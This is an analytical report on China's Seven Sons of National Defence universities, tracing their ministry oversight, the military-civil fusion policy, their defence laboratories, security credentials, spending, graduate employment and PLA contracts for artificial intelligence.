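# China's Seven Sons of National Defence universities and the military-civil fusion strategy

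## The seven universities and the policy of military-civil fusion

The Seven Sons of National Defence (国防七子) are seven Chinese public universities that answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecommunications, software and electronics and oversees the arms industry. Two are in Beijing (Beihang University and Beijing Institute of Technology), two in Harbin (Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University) and two in Nanjing (Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and the Nanjing University of Science and Technology). The seventh, Northwestern Polytechnical University, is in Xi'an. They teach civilian students and publish widely in open journals, but do much of their research for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and for the state companies that build its weapons.

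Military-civil fusion (军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each strengthens the other. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, made it a national strategy in 2015. Foreign governments often treat the seven universities as natural instruments of the policy, though they are much older than it.

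The seven universities report neither to the Central Military Commission, which oversees PLA academies such as the National University of Defense Technology, nor to the Ministry of Education, which supervises most leading civilian universities (75 in all). For that reason, Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, ranks them among the hardest Chinese universities to assess as research partners. Their two largest fields in English-language science publishing are electrical engineering and materials science, where the same result can often be used in a civilian product or a weapon.

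### Why a ministry runs universities

The arrangement dates from the 1950s, when the new People's Republic copied the Soviet system of dividing higher education into comprehensive universities, industrial universities and specialised colleges. It put many of the specialised colleges under the ministries for their fields, such as agriculture, health and finance. The defence sector got its own group in 1961, when seven schools came under a single defence-technology commission.

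In 1961 that commission was called the National Defence Science and Technology Commission (国防科学技术委员会), though sources differ on the name. Murphy gives the same Chinese name but translates it as the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND). The Chinese has no word for industry, and COSTIND was created only in 1982, when the Central Military Commission merged the older body with others.

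Five of the 1961 schools are still in the group, some under new names.

| University today | Place in the 1961 group |
|---|---|
| Beihang University | Member, as Beijing Aeronautical College |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | Member, as Beijing Industrial College |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Member |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | Member, as Nanjing Aeronautical College |
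| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Member |
| Harbin Engineering University | Joined later |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Joined later |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Member, since left |
| University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | Member, as a telecommunications college in Chengdu; since left |

China began to move away from the Soviet model in the early 1980s, and in 1999 the State Council, the country's cabinet, decided that most universities should stop reporting to ministries other than education. The exceptions included the defence schools, but also China Foreign Affairs University, which stayed with the foreign ministry, and China Women's University, which answers to the national women's federation. Reporting to a body other than the Ministry of Education therefore does not prove that a university does military work.

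The seven universities last changed owner in 2008, when the government created MIIT and gave it many of COSTIND's duties, including control of the universities. COSTIND had dealt with national defence, whereas MIIT also has a large civilian portfolio. The government also set up the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND) under MIIT to oversee the defence industry.

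### What MIIT controls

MIIT's budget lists the seven among 70 "second-tier" units that the ministry funds. Murphy does not give the amounts but assumes from the size of the ministry that they are large.

The evidence on appointments is better. Murphy looked up who had appointed the party secretary, the president and one vice-president at each university, a total of 21 posts. According to his table, MIIT decided 14 of the appointments, including all seven vice-presidents. It sent a representative to the meetings that announced the other seven, which were the top two posts at Beihang, Beijing Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University, and the party secretary's post at Harbin Institute of Technology. The headline of one news report he used attributes the choice of Northwestern Polytechnical University's president to "central" approval, so decisions on the most senior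 posts are probably made above the ministry. One of the 14 is also doubtful, because the source for the president of Harbin Institute of Technology is a 2019 notice of his earlier promotion to executive vice-president.

The universities' yearbooks record the ministry's guidance as routine meetings and personnel decisions. A MIIT personnel official sat in on the annual work report of Harbin Engineering University's leaders. The deputy director of the ministry's science and technology department visited Northwestern Polytechnical University to look into its research. In 2018 MIIT's party committee confirmed two vice-presidents of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics after their probation. Chinese state bodies ordinarily receive this kind of supervision from their parent bodies, and none of these entries records an order to do specific military research.

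SASTIND's role is less clear. Several English-language studies state that it runs the seven directly. Murphy found one Chinese primary source that agrees, a web page of a research centre at Nanjing University of Science and Technology; all the others he reviewed name MIIT. The ministry also assigns SASTIND and university relations to different deputy ministers. After seeing his evidence, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology corrected its report in March 2024. Even so, SASTIND announced in 2016 that over the following five years it would concentrate its support for higher education on the seven, which it called "military engineering universities", while continuing to back other universities through joint-construction agreements. It did not explain what the support consisted of.

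### From Deng's integration to Xi's national strategy

The policy has a separate history that starts two decades after the 1961 list. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader from the late 1970s, promoted what officials then called civil-military integration (军民结合, *junmin jiehe*). Only conversion, in which arms factories turned to civilian goods, became firmly established. Lafferty writes in *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, a chapter in a US National Defense University book, that civilian technology, talent and capital had barely begun to move into defence when later leaders took up that effort.

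Worries about military technology and its cost drove the change. The Gulf War of 1991 persuaded Chinese strategists that technology decides wars, but keeping up was enormously expensive. The leadership did not want to pay for it through the defence budget alone, partly because many in China blame the Soviet collapse on military spending. Sharing resources looked cheaper, since the state was paying twice when a civilian institute and an arms institute both drew grants to study the same technology.

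Hu Jintao gave the policy its present name in his report to the 2007 party congress, when he called for a "path of military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics". The term appeared four times in the 2011–2015 five-year plan, which set government priorities, and ten times in the next plan, according to *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

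The administration of military-civil fusion lagged behind its rhetoric. A 2010 directive, the main guide to fusion in weapons research until 2015, divided responsibility among at least 20 institutions. The highest office devoted solely to the policy was a department inside MIIT. Lafferty describes it as a facilitator with no visible power to set or enforce anything, since higher-ranking agencies controlled the institutes it was meant to coordinate. From 2012 MIIT also led a yearly meeting of 23 military and civilian departments, but all had equal rank, so none could settle disputes. MIIT, which owned the seven universities, was thus the policy's nominal home but had little authority over the rest of the system. In March 2015 Xi announced that fusion would become a national strategy, and the Politburo, the party's leading body, ratified this a year later.

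### The Commission

On 22 January 2017 the Politburo created the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, headed by Xi. According to the state news agency Xinhua's announcement, *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017), the commission was responsible for "decision-making, deliberation and coordination" on major questions and answered to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the country's top few leaders. That placed it above every ministry. Three other Standing Committee members, Li Keqiang, Liu Yunshan and Zhang Gaoli, became deputy heads. Zhang also ran the commission's office, a job that normally goes to someone more junior.

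The Commission held its first plenary session in June 2017 and its second on 22 September. At the second, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (2017), members adopted a plan for the defence industry up to 2020, guidelines on fusion within the industry and on military logistics, and a draft regulation on economic projects closely related to defence. In a statement, they demanded fair competition in the arms industry and told the military to stop building a closed supply system of its own. The report does not mention universities.

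A third meeting followed in March 2018. Later evidence of the Commission's work is mostly appointments. After the 2022 party congress, the Asia Society identified Lei Fanpei, an aerospace engineer, as executive deputy director of the Commission's office, with the rank of minister. Li Qiang, the premier, and Wang Huning, another Standing Committee member, have since replaced the original deputy heads, and Shao Xinyu now appears as director of the office.

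Over the same years, officials largely stopped using the word "fusion" in public. Ho noted in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* that the premier's annual report to the legislature, which had mentioned fusion since 2014, omitted it in 2020. The party's recommendations for the 2021–2025 plan instead used the phrase "unity between the PLA and the people", which Defense One (2021) traced to Mao Zedong's early writings, and the finished plan also omitted "fusion". Liza Tobin, who was China director at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, credits American pressure. "We made it radioactive, and in their discourse, they went into retreat," she said in The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024).

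The phrase that replaced "military-civil fusion" is the clumsier "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power*, reported that Xi revived it before military delegates in March 2023 after years of little mention. It still appeared in Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*, a survey of party documents from late 2025. MP-IDSA's *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, from an Indian defence institute, treats it as the successor to fusion. Both phrases had already appeared in Xi's report to the 2017 party congress, as Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration* pointed out, so the replacement can't be only a euphemism coined under foreign pressure. It is also broader, covering economic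 and technology planning as a whole. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article in The Diplomat written after the 2026–2030 plan appeared in March 2026, concludes that Beijing stopped talking about fusion but kept the strategy.

### From the Commission to the universities

Xinhua documented the rank of Xi's Commission and the guidelines it adopted for the defence industry, and budgets, appointment notices and yearbooks document MIIT's control of the seven universities. The link between the Commission's policy and MIIT's management of the universities is inferred. MIIT still has a department for advancing fusion, apparently the old one under a new name, but Murphy could not establish how it relates to the universities. In June 2017, the month of the Commission's first session, MIIT formed the seven into an association, the "G7". The association left so little public trace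 that its purpose is unknown, and the timing does not establish a connection to the Commission.

Universities received their clearest instruction in 2018, when the Ministry of Education and two other central bodies used guidance for the Double First-Class plan to tell participants to take part in military-civil fusion. The plan is China's programme for raising selected universities and disciplines to world standing. All seven belong to it, but so do Peking University, Tsinghua University and many others that no defence ministry oversees. Sinopsis' *The foundation of innovation under military-civil fusion*, a policy brief on the universities' role, describes this plan and the two elite-university programmes before it as the means by which universities became the base of China's innovation system, and so of fusion. We therefore learn less from the instruction about the seven, which did not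 need it, than about the other universities.

### How far fusion has gone

American officials have often described fusion as already achieved. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must by law share technology with the military. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai disputed this in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief from the Center for a New American Security. They found no statute that makes participation compulsory. A draft fusion law had been stuck in the legislature since 2018, and Chinese experts complained that the policy lacked legal standing. Kania and Laskai argued that the state can force a single company to hand over an invention but can't coerce thousands of suppliers into inventing things together.

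They called fusion "primarily aspirational". Their best evidence is a pair of Chinese estimates that less than 1 percent of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2010 and 2 percent did in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles. Over $68.5 billion was promised through more than 35 investment funds, but some of the funds seem to have claimed more money than they raised, and some may have financed the state arms companies that the policy was supposed to open to competition.

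Lafferty, drawing mainly on Chinese critics, attributes the slow progress to officials who waited for their superiors to solve problems, local governments that put local interests first, and industries that each pursued their own version of the policy. The government's annual report on fusion found that some people took any contact between soldiers and civilians as proof of success, so counting agreements and ceremonies may overstate the policy's progress. Lafferty thought the Commission might break the deadlock, but he was writing in roughly its first year and judged it too early to tell. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military Industrial Group of China*, the defence industry's habit of keeping research inside its own companies and institutes was also an obstacle for universities.

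Later assessments give the policy more credit. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that it was a "consequential component" of Beijing's effort to overtake the United States. Lee (2025), in *Role of Military Civil Fusion*, holds that it has sped up the PLA's modernization, although bureaucratic delay and dependence on foreign semiconductors hold it back. These judgements are compatible with the earlier ones, because a policy can fail to merge the civilian and defence economies and still deliver useful drones and satellites, fields in which Kania and Laskai already saw results in 2021.

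Most of this argument concerns private companies and applies poorly to the seven. They had been defence schools for 46 years before Hu's speech and 54 years before Xi's announcement, so they already had access to defence work. Policy may still have deepened their ties. Murphy cites a 2022 study by Wang and Zhang that found joint patents between the seven and the defence industry rising steadily, especially since 2010. The directive on weapons research was issued that year, but the Commission was not created until well afterwards. The 1961 system was built to produce weapons contracts at universities like Beihang, so better evidence of fusion would be work that system did not provide for, such as a private company supplying the PLA with technology from a Beihang laboratory.

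## Official records of classified research, laboratories and graduates

Much of what outsiders know about the seven universities' defence work comes from the graduate employment reports, research budgets, laboratory pages and news about official permits that the universities publish. Joske (2019) collected these records in *China Defence Universities Tracker* for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, with funding from the US State Department. He and his colleagues relied mainly on the Chinese-language websites of universities and government agencies.

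According to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), the institute enlarged the resulting database in September 2025. It now covers more than 180 institutions and has new material on partnerships with defence conglomerates, the large state groups that make China's weapons. ASPI was still adding entries in November 2026. Some of the original evidence is no longer online because key Chinese government and university pages disappeared after 2019. ASPI keeps the dead links, since a few are the last public evidence of facts such as a university's clearance level. A researcher who repeated the 2019 search today would probably find less, even if the universities' work had not changed. Most of the available totals for credentials, spending and graduates still date from 2015 to 2019.

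### Security credentials

A Chinese university or company needs a "weapons and equipment research and production unit secrecy credential" (武器装备科研生产单位保密资格) before it can take part in classified weapons projects. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection, SASTIND and the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department, or their local counterparts, examine applicants and oversee the awards.

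The three classes of credentials, first to third, correspond roughly to top-secret, secret and confidential clearances. An institution may join projects up to its own level, and it must meet set standards for protecting classified research and managing the people who do it. Beijing Institute of Technology announced in April 2006 that it had passed the examination, and Joske reproduced a photograph of its top-secret plaque. His account relies on rules from 2008 and describes the classes as of 2019, so regulators may have revised them since.

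PLA units appear to be outside the credential system but use it to screen the organisations they work with. Many of their procurement notices, including one from 2019 for work on a shielded machine room, require bidders to hold a credential. This presumably saves the units from vetting each bidder's handling of secrets themselves.

More than 150 universities held a credential of some class by November 2017, so having one does not distinguish the seven from many other Chinese universities. The top class distinguishes them much better, since in 2019 Joske could identify only eight universities that held it, including all seven. There may have been more, because he could count only universities whose class had become public.

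A credential proves that the state has cleared a university for classified work up to a stated level, and it is good evidence that some of the university's staff do such work. It doesn't identify them, because it covers the whole institution. Even a mathematician at Beihang who has never seen a classified document works for a university with a first-class credential. Counting every paper from a credentialed university as military research would put much of Chinese science in that category.

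Evidence about individual staff is less complete but more specific. In a 2018 article in a journal of Nanjing University of Science and Technology, Qu Yi estimated that more than half of the academics at the seven universities had worked on defence projects. Joske found that hundreds of the universities' scientists sat on PLA expert committees. Pan Quan, a specialist in automatic target recognition at Northwestern Polytechnical University, listed three such committees in his online biography, with parts of two of the committees' names blanked out. A vice-president of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics had been deputy chief architect for the structural strength of the J-15, a carrier-based fighter.

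### Types of defence laboratory

By 2019 Joske had identified more than 160 defence laboratories at civilian universities, most of them belonging to three official types.

| Type | Number identified | Usual label in English |
|---|---|---|
| Defence key laboratory (国防科技重点实验室) | 39 | National key laboratory |
| Defence key discipline laboratory (国防重点学科实验室) | 36 | "Fundamental science" laboratory |
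| Ministry of Education defence key laboratory (教育部国防重点实验室) | 53 | Ministry of Education laboratory, sometimes with "B-category" |

Defence key laboratories receive the most money and have the same rank as state key laboratories, the top class in the civilian system. China set up the first in 1991 and had 74 by 2009, divided among universities, defence conglomerates and PLA units. Rules from 2003 put them under both SASTIND's predecessor and the PLA's General Armaments Department. The PLA dissolved that department in 2016, and Joske thought two offices of the Central Military Commission might have taken over its role. Defence key discipline laboratories date from about 2007 and rank lower. The Ministry of Education approves the laboratories that carry its name, which earlier researchers had not studied.

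The English names of these laboratories often hide their purpose. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) examined 45 defence laboratories that had published with American researchers and found that most omit "defence" or "national defence" from their official English names. A clear example is the Defence Key Laboratory of Ballistics (弹道国防科技重点实验室) at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which calls itself the National Key Laboratory of Transient Physics in English. Many laboratories also omit these terms from their Chinese names, so searches in Chinese will miss some of them.

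A laboratory's official defence designation is of limited use even when it is public. Stoff and colleagues, whose non-profit group campaigns for tighter American rules on research with China, concede that separating official defence laboratories from others that do defence research may be "a semantic exercise". They could not establish what criteria the government uses to award the designation.

### Counting the laboratories at the seven

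The fullest public list of defence key laboratories comes from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI). Its 2025 report, *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System*, profiles 98 laboratories, up from 56 in the early 2023 edition. The increase probably reflects better searching more than new construction, because there was generally less public information about the 42 added laboratories, and some had been missed for that reason.

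An undated CASI database, separate from the 2025 directory, lists the parent bodies of 107 laboratories. Twenty-four of its entries belong wholly or partly to the Seven Sons universities. The database includes three laboratories that have lost or appear to have lost the status.

| University | Defence key laboratories | Examples of their fields |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 6 | Drones, solid rocket engines, underwater information and control |
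| Beihang University | 5 | Aircraft engines, flight control, inertial technology |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | 4 | Fuses, vehicle transmissions |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 4 | Composites for special environments, tunable gas lasers |
| Harbin Engineering University | 2 | Underwater acoustics, military underwater robots |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | 2 | Helicopter rotors, helicopter transmissions |
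| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | 1 | Ballistics |

All other civilian universities have ten laboratories, excluding one that has apparently been downgraded. The total of 34 is slightly below Joske's 39. Double counting may explain part of the gap, because CASI believes that two laboratories ASPI lists separately at Beijing Institute of Technology are one laboratory with two names.

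Half of the 24 laboratories also have a defence conglomerate's research institute as a parent, although CASI marks a couple of these affiliations as only possible. All four laboratories at Beijing Institute of Technology are joint ventures with Norinco, the main maker of land weapons. The two helicopter laboratories in Nanjing have partners at the state aircraft and aircraft-engine companies. Such ties are still forming, and in July 2026 ASPI recorded an agreement between Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and the engine company's materials institute for the 2026–2030 plan period.

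These counts may overstate the universities' share of the whole system. CASI found that university laboratories were generally more open about their work than company laboratories, and that PLA laboratories disclosed the least. Any laboratory missing from the lists is therefore more likely to belong to a company or the PLA than to a university.

### A drone laboratory and a welding laboratory

Northwestern Polytechnical University's drone laboratory belongs to the top class of defence laboratories, which the PLA and SASTIND supervise jointly. Its Chinese name, 无人机特种技术国防科技重点实验室, translates as Defence Science and Technology Key Laboratory of UAV Special Technology. It is part of the university's School of Aeronautics, and no company or PLA unit is listed as a second parent institution. According to Joske, it had received over ¥420 million (A$87 million) since its founding in 2001, or about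 ¥23 million a year.

A foreign editor or university office would have trouble recognising the laboratory from a paper. CASI searched a Chinese database of journal articles and found at least seven English versions of the laboratory's name, including "State Key Laboratory of UAV Special Technology" and "National Key Laboratory of Science and Technology on UAV". None contained the word "defence". Once someone has matched the name, though, the address is much stronger evidence than the university's security credential, because it ties the authors to a laboratory that the PLA helps to supervise. It does not show whether the PLA used the research in a particular paper.

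The welding laboratory at Harbin Institute of Technology is harder to classify. Its English name, State Key Laboratory of Advanced Welding and Joining, accurately translates the Chinese (先进焊接与连接国家重点实验室), and neither mentions defence. *China's State Key Laboratory System* (Weinstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes state key laboratories as serving both the defence and commercial sectors, so the name alone is little help in determining whether the laboratory does defence research.

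The argument for calling it a defence laboratory is that a missile developer runs it. California Insider's *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds*, a news account of Stoff and colleagues' study, reports that the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology operates the laboratory inside the university. The academy belongs to one of China's two main missile conglomerates and develops space rockets and intercontinental ballistic missiles. ASPI also includes the laboratory in its profile of Harbin Institute of Technology's defence work. The CASI database, which follows the official title, omits it.

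Totals from different sources are hard to compare because the sources define defence laboratories differently. ASPI's category is especially wide. In July 2026 it listed Beihang's Beijing Key Laboratory of Fusion Reactor Materials and Components under "Major Defence Laboratories", although the name suggests a municipal research programme. A narrow definition would leave out the missile academy's role in Harbin, but the number of laboratories counted under a broad definition can rise without any change in what the universities do.

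### Defence shares of research spending

The seven universities spent ¥13.79 billion (A$2.88 billion) on research in 2016. Joske estimated that about half of their research spending goes to defence, and gave figures for two of them. Harbin Institute of Technology spent ¥1.973 billion on defence research in 2018, or 52 percent of its research budget. Beihang's share was roughly 60 percent, according to a development plan the university published in December 2017.

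These are large sums for universities. Harbin's figure of about A$400 million was close to the Australian government's entire defence science and technology budget of just under A$469 million. In 2018, four of the seven ranked among China's top five universities for research funding per member of research staff.

The percentages are inexact because Joske doesn't define defence research for either university. One figure may include civilian-looking work for a conglomerate that the other leaves out. The estimate for the group may also be wrong if the other five universities differ much from Harbin and Beihang. It still seems safe to conclude that defence was a main area of research at these two, though both spent at least 40% of their research money on other work.

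### Where the graduates go

Joske added up figures from the universities' employment reports, using 2017 data for Northwestern Polytechnical University and Harbin Engineering University and 2018 data for the rest. More than 10,000 graduates a year joined the defence sector, just under 30 percent of those who took jobs. The share was higher among people with doctorates. At Beihang, 51 percent of 2016 PhD graduates went into defence.

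Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite universities and found that defence conglomerates had directly hired 6,000 graduates from 29 of them. Three quarters of those graduates, about 4,500 people, came from the Seven Sons, which is less than half of Joske's total.

The two studies count different employers. CSET counted only direct recruitment by state-owned defence companies. Joske used the universities' own category of defence employers, which Harbin Institute of Technology defined in its 2018 report. It includes the conglomerates and their subordinate units, but also:

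- the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs nuclear weapons;
- SASTIND and its subordinate units;
- the universities under MIIT, which means the seven themselves;
- some companies that supply key components for military products.

A new PhD graduate from Harbin who became a lecturer at Beihang would therefore count as a defence recruit for Joske but not for CSET. The two figures also cover different years, and CSET may have excluded some subsidiaries by counting only direct hires. Joske's figure better shows how many graduates stay in the defence sector as the universities define it, while CSET's better shows how much the arms companies depend on the seven universities.

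Most graduates in Joske's data took jobs outside the defence sector. Huawei, the telecommunications company, was the largest employer of Harbin Institute of Technology's 2018 graduates, followed by a state construction group. The main aircraft conglomerate, AVIC, was third, and conglomerates for military electronics, missiles and spacecraft were fifth to seventh. CSET found that the arms companies recruited far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees, which fits the high share of Beihang's doctoral graduates who joined them.

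Some students commit to an employer before they graduate. Since 2007 the government has run a National Defence Science and Technology Scholarship, which goes to 2,000 students a year across the country. A conglomerate or the nuclear weapons programme sponsors each student to study a designated field, and the student must then work for the sponsor for five years. CSET found that 13 American technology companies set up programmes with the seven universities in 2018 and 2019, mainly to train teaching staff and develop courses in machine learning, big data and chip design.

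### Joint construction beyond the seven

Military-civil fusion brought more change to universities that the defence sector did not already own. The main instrument was the joint-construction agreement (共建), which SASTIND or its predecessor signed with the body in charge of a university, usually the Ministry of Education or a provincial government. That body kept control of the university, but a defence agency also supervised it. Joske found 101 such agreements between 1999 and 2019, covering 61 universities. These universities range from Peking University and Tsinghua University to provincial schools such as Shenyang Ligong University.

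Fifty-seven of the agreements date from the last five years of the period, including at least 38 from 2016, the year after Xi made fusion a national strategy. Nine of the 61 universities also have a defence conglomerate as a supervisor.

SASTIND's stated aim is to turn these schools into "universities with national defence characteristics". It first approves defence research areas, such as armament technology or materials science, and pays to develop them. Shenyang Ligong University described its areas as the foundation for applying to set up a defence key discipline laboratory. SASTIND also helps the universities join military projects, which require security credentials if the work is classified.

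Jilin University reported in 2016 that SASTIND wanted five to eight research areas and one or two defence laboratories at each supervised university by 2020. SASTIND made uneven progress, approving at least 280 areas at 53 universities between 2015 and 2019, an average of about five each. Joske doubted that it would fully meet its targets, but he still thought the programme might be the largest attempt to bring universities into defence research since China's economic reforms began in the late 1970s.

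The seven were receiving funding for defence research areas much earlier and on a larger scale. In the 2006–2010 plan period, Northwestern Polytechnical University received ¥99.1 million for 34 areas and Harbin Institute of Technology received ¥133.2 million for 47, or about ¥3 million an area. Shenyang Aerospace University, one of the 61, expected ¥7 million for each of its five areas in 2018, so the later entrants may have had far fewer areas but received more for each.

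Recruitment was still lopsided in 2019. If all seven were among the 29 universities in CSET's hiring data, they supplied an average of about 640 recruits each to the arms companies, while the other 22 averaged fewer than 70. CSET nonetheless concluded that the vast majority of China's civilian universities have at least some connection with the defence industry.

The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, comes closest to the seven. It has had three joint-construction agreements since 2000, and the military electronics conglomerate CETC became one of its supervisors in 2006. By 2019 it had at least seven defence laboratories and ten designated research areas. About 30 percent of its research spending went to defence in 2015, and 16.4 percent of its employed graduates entered the sector in 2017, both a little over half the level at the seven. But it too was one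 of the defence schools of 1961, so much of this work may predate military-civil fusion. Universities without that history, such as Jilin or Shandong, would be a better test of what the agreements changed.

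## Military contracts for artificial intelligence

The PLA makes some purchases through public tenders. It publishes an invitation to bid, then an award notice that lists the winner and usually the price and the strongest rival bidders. An award notice therefore links a university to a paying customer and a specific project, which a security credential or a laboratory's title cannot do.

In the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 award notices related to artificial intelligence (AI) from January 2023 to December 2024. They believe this is the largest dataset of its kind in any public analysis. The PLA was the buyer in most cases, and defence conglomerates in some of the others.

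The researchers first searched procurement documents for Chinese keywords. They then sorted the results twice, once by checking project titles against longer keyword lists and once by having a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, compare each notice with a written definition. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. The same model extracted the titles, prices, winners and bidders, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

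Their definition of AI was broad. It excluded medical systems but included drones, robots, specialised chips and data processing, and the list of title words contained "server", "simulation" and "data". Some of the contracts are therefore for ordinary military computing.

1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent bodies named on their websites, then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won two or more.

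### What the seven won

The seven universities won 114 contracts, and each won at least two. Northwestern Polytechnical University led with 33, while Harbin Engineering University won 10 and Nanjing University of Science and Technology won 9. The other four won the remaining 62. Together, the seven won more than the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state network of research institutes (92), or the most successful conglomerate, the military electronics group CETC (90).

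The Seven Sons universities accounted for about 4 percent of all the notices and about 27 percent of the 423 contracts won by research institutions. The 4 percent figure is low partly because about 1,200 organisations won only one contract each. The seven universities won about 7 percent of the roughly 1,600 contracts that went to repeat winners.

The conglomerates and other state-owned companies earned much more per contract than universities did.

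| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Total of stated prices (US$) | Average contract (US$) | Contracts with no stated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | 242.9 million | 747,340 | 21% |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 100.8 million | 170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | 55 | 43.4 million | 161,438 | 36% |

The Chinese Academy of Sciences accounted for $19.8 million of the research institutions' total, which leaves at most $23.6 million, or about ¥170 million, for the seven universities over two years. Harbin Institute of Technology alone spent more than ten times that on defence research in 2018. Contracts without a stated price would raise the universities' total, but probably not by enough to match Harbin's spending.

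A Beihang graduate who now teaches in the United States told The Wire China that military contracts were "a small amount" of the university's work. That is hard to reconcile with the 60 percent defence share in Beihang's development plan, unless most of the defence money comes from other sources, such as state grants and work for the conglomerates.

Public notices also leave out classified purchases. All seven universities hold the top security credential, so the notices probably miss more of their military work than they would of a new software company's. McFaul and colleagues warn that their dataset does not represent all the PLA's AI purchases.

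The data also lack a set of notices from January to April 2023, which makes growth harder to measure. From May to December, the count rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study gives it as 16 percent.

### What the titles reveal

Contract titles are often vague. In November 2023 Northwestern Polytechnical University won a contract worth almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Two months later it won another, worth about $167,000, to develop a decision and control system that combines human and machine input.

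Harbin Engineering University's contract for a "Mission Reconstruction Model for UUV Swarms" is easier to interpret. The model is presumably meant to replan the mission of a group of unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs) when circumstances change. The job fits the university's established work, since it has a defence key laboratory for military underwater robots. Nanjing University of Science and Technology won a contract for a controller to help robots handle objects dexterously, which could be equally useful in factories and weapons programmes.

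McFaul and colleagues conclude that China's defence universities do applied development for the PLA as well as basic research. Several contract titles support this, since they list a working model or controller as the product. The award notices usually name the winning university but not the laboratory that did the work. For example, none of the four research centres that the study describes at Northwestern Polytechnical and Harbin Engineering appears in the notices.

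### New suppliers and old ones

Military-civil fusion was meant to open the arms market to organisations outside the traditional defence sector. Companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and made up over 70 percent of the repeat winners. Most were small, and two-thirds were founded after 2010.

Established suppliers still did best individually. Seven state-owned conglomerates, three of the seven universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences took 11 of the top 15 places. The speech-recognition specialist iFlytek Digital was the only company outside state ownership to win 20 or more contracts.

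The line between new and old suppliers is also less clear than these totals suggest, because McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies disclosed about their owners. One of their "nontraditional vendors" is Sichuan Tengden, which sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force. This is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state groups supplying a complete military system. But Tengden's founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in the company.

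The study cites similar success rates as a sign of competition. Research institutions and companies without declared state ownership each won 61 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, and state-owned companies won 63 percent. These rates are weak evidence because the notices list no more than three bidders, which leaves out many failed bids, and because the rates cover only organisations that had won at least twice.

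### Civilian universities

Research institutions other than the Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won about half of the contracts that went to research institutions. McFaul and colleagues put the number at 224, but their totals imply 217.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts, close to the Seven Sons' average of 16 and more than Harbin Engineering University won. One, published in November 2023, was for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions. The Ministry of Education supervises Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the study counts it as civilian. However, the university belonged to the 1961 group of defence schools and has research agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding conglomerates. Its military contracts may continue an old relationship, so they are doubtful evidence that fusion created a new one.

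Universities with less defence history also won contracts. Of the 51 universities that won at least two, 14 had only a "low" or "medium" risk rating in ASPI's database of Chinese defence research, and another eight were missing from it. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software to model the surroundings of unmanned vehicles. Beijing University of Technology, which was missing from the database, won a contract for prototype hardware that helps groups of unmanned vehicles navigate together. A foreign partner who checked only the database would have had little warning of this military work.

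This evidence does not establish that Xi's policy brought them in. McFaul and colleagues call the policy's role "unclear", though they also suggest that Beijing's efforts to widen the supplier base "may be yielding results". Seventy-three of the companies were founded between 2015 and 2017, just as fusion became a national strategy, but China's civilian technology sector was also growing fast then. The data begin in 2023, so they cannot show whether civilian universities won less military work before 2015.

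### What the PLA asked for

In a sequel, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied the PLA's invitations to bid rather than the contract winners. They collected more than 9,000 invitations from the same two years and read a large subset, concentrating on command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

The requests included software to identify submarines by sound, combine data from different sensors and calculate satellite orbits. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Another was for a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes.

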